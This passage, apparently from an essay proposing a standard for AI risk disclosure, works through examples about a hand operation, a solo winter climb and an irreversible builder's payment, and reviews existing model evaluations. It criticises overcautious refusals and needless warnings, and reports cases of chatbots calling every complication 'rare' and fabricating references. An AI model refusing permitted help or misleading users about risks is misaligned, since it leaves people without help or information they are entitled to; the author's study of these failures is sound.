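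This experiment measured approval rather than understanding, and none of its participants were about to have surgery. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) found a few randomised trials with real patients. In one, patients who asked GPT-3 their questions understood the risks of coronary angiography, an X-ray test of the heart's arteries, better than patients who went through the usual consent process with a doctor. In another, people who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were slightly less anxious afterwards than those who didn't. The trials had some risk of bias, partly because patients knew which group they were in, but they showed no sign that this kind of explanation frightens people.

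### A full answer about the operation

Suppose a user asks whether to have the operation from the earlier examples, which affects a nerve in the hand. All the figures are invented. An assistant that followed the standard might write:

> Of 1,000 people who have this operation, about 800 get relief from their pain and 5 have permanent nerve damage, which can mean numbness or weakness in the hand. Of 1,000 who have physiotherapy, about 500 get relief and none have nerve damage from it. Without either treatment, the pain will probably stay. The nerve damage figure comes from one study of 1,000 patients, so the true rate could be from 2 to 12 in 1,000. You could ask your surgeon how their own patients have done. The risk of nerve damage remains even if the surgeon does everything right, but you can reduce some other risks. If you smoke, for example, stopping a few weeks beforehand makes infection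 less likely. Surgery gives you the better chance of relief, but if losing feeling in your hand would end your career, physiotherapy may suit you better, and you could still have surgery later if it doesn't work. What do you most need your hand for? I can also go through the less serious risks, or help you book whichever treatment you choose.

"Numbness or weakness in the hand" describes what the injury would be like, and the sentence about the surgeon doing everything right makes clear that skill can't prevent it. The assistant gives this information before asking what the user needs their hand for, so the user can decide without answering.

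A worse answer would be "Nerve damage is rare, and most patients do very well." It gives no number or alternative, and the reassurance may not be accurate. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters, describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT wrote consent letters for cosmetic operations and labelled every complication "rare", including the common ones. Newer models may not do this.

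"All surgery carries risks, so please consult a qualified professional" is a poor disclosure because it doesn't name any specific risk. An answer can get all the numbers right and still fail if it ends with "But remember, nerve damage is permanent." That sentence repeats a warning the user has just read and ends the answer by emphasizing the harm.

### A full answer about the climb

Suppose a climber tells the assistant that she has climbed alone in winter for ten years. She wants a timetable for climbing a particular gully alone on Saturday. The route and its accident record are invented for this example.

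> I'd plan to leave the hut at 4 am, start the gully by 6 and be off the top by 10, before the sun reaches the slope above it. If you aren't past the narrow section by 8, I'd recommend turning back, because retreating gets much harder after that. Ice can fall from above however well you climb, and even a broken ankle could be fatal if you're alone. Three people have died climbing this gully alone in the past ten years, but I don't know how many have done it safely, so I can't estimate the odds. You can reduce the avalanche risk by checking Friday evening's forecast and staying away if there's fresh wind-blown snow. A satellite beacon or a partner would bring help sooner. If you'd still rather go alone, the east ridge has much less falling ice. I can add escape routes or a kit list if you'd like.

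The timetable comes first because she asked for it. Its turnaround time also protects her better than a general warning would. The assistant could leave out the remark about the ankle, since she surely knows that an injury is more dangerous when she is alone. The three deaths are more useful to mention because she is less likely to know about them.

The assistant is right not to estimate her chance of dying. Three deaths in those ten years would mean a risk of 1 in 100 if 300 people had climbed the gully alone, but 1 in 1,000 if 3,000 had. An answer of "about 1 in 500" would look more informative, but the assistant would have made the figure up.

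"I can't help plan a solo winter climb. Please hire a guide" is worse because it doesn't help with the choice she has made. She may well go anyway, without knowing when to turn back. The assistant could also give her a thin plan in the hope of putting her off. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid this, which it describes as helping with a "watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". "With your experience, you'll be fine" hides the part of the risk that her experience can't reduce.

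If she had written that she didn't care whether she came back, the assistant should treat the message as a possible suicidal crisis and not as a request for a timetable.

### A full answer before a payment

In the third case, a user asks an agent to pay the deposit on a builder's emailed invoice. The agent can send a bank transfer but can't reverse it.

> I'm ready to send £4,800 to Hill Builders, account ending 4471. Once it's gone, I can't get it back. This isn't the account you paid in March. The builder may have changed banks, or someone may have altered the invoice. Could you ring them before I pay, using a number you already have, not the one on the invoice? Even if the account is right, you could lose the deposit if the firm goes bust before starting work. I don't know how likely that is. Paying by credit card might let you claim the money back, or you could ask to pay in stages. Shall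 I wait while you call, ask the builder about paying by card, or send it now?

Phoning the builder removes most of the risk of fraud, but the builder could still go bust. The agent doesn't know the rates for these risks, so it states the amount at stake instead. If the user replies "I've rung them, send it", the agent should send the money without asking anything else.

An assistant should tell the user what could go wrong before sending a payment. "Are you sure you want to continue?" leaves out the risk, and "Payment sent. Bear in mind that transfers are hard to reverse" includes it too late for the user to act on it. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists giving users the information they need for their own decisions among the ways to limit harm from an assistant's mistakes.

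The agent shouldn't ask this much about every purchase. Suppose the user values the attention an interruption takes at about 50p, and asking always prevents the loss if something is wrong. Asking about a £4,800 transfer is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the money is above 1 in 9,600, but for a £6 book the chance would have to be above 1 in 12. Anthropic also lists needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. But it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could do severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if asked. An ordinary deposit presumably wouldn't do harm that serious, but transferring someone's life savings to an unfamiliar account might.

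Deleting files is often easier to make safe. If a user asks the agent to delete 12,000 old photos and the agent can move them to a folder that empties after 30 days, it only needs to tell the user about the folder in one line. If deletion would be immediate and permanent, the agent should first say whether a backup exists.

### Testing whether it works

A company could test the standard on people facing a real decision by randomly assigning them to get either its assistant's ordinary answers or answers that meet the eight conditions. It could then ask both groups how many of 1,000 patients have nerve damage after surgery, how many get relief from physiotherapy, and whether a better surgeon could remove the risk. Asking again a week later would show what they remembered.

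The company could also repeat the earlier test of whether choices change with the wording. With 1,000 people reading each version, a difference in choices of up to about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Finding out whether choices fit people's values is harder. One way is to ask people, before they choose, what chance of permanent nerve damage they would accept to raise their chance of relief from 500 to 800 in 1,000. Surgery suits those who would accept more than 5 in 1,000, and physiotherapy suits those who would accept less. Many people won't have a settled answer, and the question may influence them, but a rough measure is better than counting how many choose each treatment.

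Suppose surgery suits 70 of 100 people and physiotherapy suits the other 30. With ordinary answers, 70 people choose surgery, but 20 of them would be better off with physiotherapy, and 20 others choose physiotherapy when surgery would suit them better. With better answers, 70 still choose surgery, but only 5 people are wrong in each direction. Mistakes fall from 40 to 10, but a company that looked only at how many people chose surgery would see no change.

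The last test is to count needless warnings. Reviewers would read a sample of conversations and judge whether each warning could have helped the user decide. They must also count missing warnings, because otherwise an assistant that never warned anybody would get a perfect score.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations involve a material risk. One assistant warns in all 1,000, so 900 of its warnings are needless. Another gives 90 of the 100 necessary warnings and 30 needless ones. If a missed warning is 50 times as bad as a needless one, the second assistant does better, because its 10 missed warnings and 30 needless ones are together as bad as 530 needless warnings. The first does better only if a missed warning is more than 87 times as bad as a needless one.

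### What existing evaluations measure

AI companies and researchers already test whether models follow published rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points from the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply's compliance from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 passes. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%.

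That is fewer than three conversations per point, so the test provides little evidence about any one rule, such as telling users about side effects. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. The conversations are simple and text-only and don't cover agents, so the test would miss the payment case.

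*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) independently audited 16 models, using 20 prompts for each rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's published principles 84% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash followed a set from Google 64% of the time. Companies have since replaced these models, but a more lasting problem is that the judge models differed in strictness and could mark a good answer as a violation when a rule was ambiguous. Ahmed and colleagues think this happened with OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, which is relevant here because it concerns when to warn people.

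Tests of health answers mostly measure the text too. OpenAI's HealthBench uses a model to check answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and colleagues (2025) asked three surgeons to judge what four chatbots wrote about six cancer operations. The surgeons looked for risks, benefits, alternatives and the consequences of having no treatment, which is close to the first three conditions. But finding a risk in the text doesn't show whether a patient would understand it.

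An answer can score high for accuracy and still omit risks. In one study reviewed by Dababneh and colleagues, GPT-4 averaged 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy on 30 questions about eye care, although its answers lacked information on adverse events. All 18 studies of patient education in the review assessed accuracy, and half also assessed readability.

### Length, missing data and developers' instructions

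A disclosure with all this can still be short enough for people to read in a chat. The answer about the operation is about 175 words, which most adults can read in under a minute. Decision aids made consultations only 1.5 minutes longer when doctors used them during the appointment, and made no clear difference to the length when patients used them beforehand. Most questions involve no material risk, so they need no such disclosure.

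For a user who wants a shorter disclosure, the assistant could write: "Of 1,000 people who have surgery, 800 get relief and 5 have permanent nerve damage. Of 1,000 who have physiotherapy, 500 get relief and none have that damage. Do you want more detail?" This leaves out how uncertain the figure is and what risk the user can reduce, so the assistant should add both before the user commits to a treatment.

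Shortening a disclosure can make its description of the risks worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, describes a Korean study in which a language model edited information about liver surgery. The text became easier to read by two measures, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower.

A more serious objection is that the assistant often lacks the data. Good figures exist for some operations and medicines, but hardly any for a particular gully or builder. An assistant that had to give numbers might invent them. GPT-4 fabricated 37% of the 27 references it gave in a study of its answers about orthopaedic surgery, which is also in the review by Dababneh and colleagues. Newer models probably do better, but they would still be under pressure to produce a figure. The second condition therefore applies only where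 good figures exist. Elsewhere the assistant should describe what could happen and say that it doesn't know how often.

Sometimes researchers have measured only the risk or only the benefit. If they have counted the injuries from an operation but not the patients it helps, an exact "5 in 1,000" beside "many people feel better" may draw too much attention to the harm. The assistant should say which figure is missing, because the user may otherwise think that only the available one matters.

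Finally, a developer may tell the assistant not to mention risks at all. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it discusses, often without giving a reason. In its example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that passengers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should comply and tell a passenger who asks that it can't discuss the subject. But it shouldn't follow an instruction to withhold information in a way that damages users' interests. An instruction from a cosmetic surgery company to promote an operation and hide its complications would surely do that. As described earlier, OpenAI's October 2025 rules gave users weaker protection.

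Under the proposed standard, a clinic's assistant could tell users that it doesn't compare treatments. But if it told a user that surgery relieves pain in 800 of 1,000 patients, it would also have to mention the 5 who suffer nerve damage. Anthropic also wants Claude to give basic safety information whenever someone's life is at risk, regardless of the business's instructions. A climbing shop could limit Claude to questions about equipment, but if a customer wrote that she was about to set out under a severe avalanche warning, Claude should still tell her about the danger.
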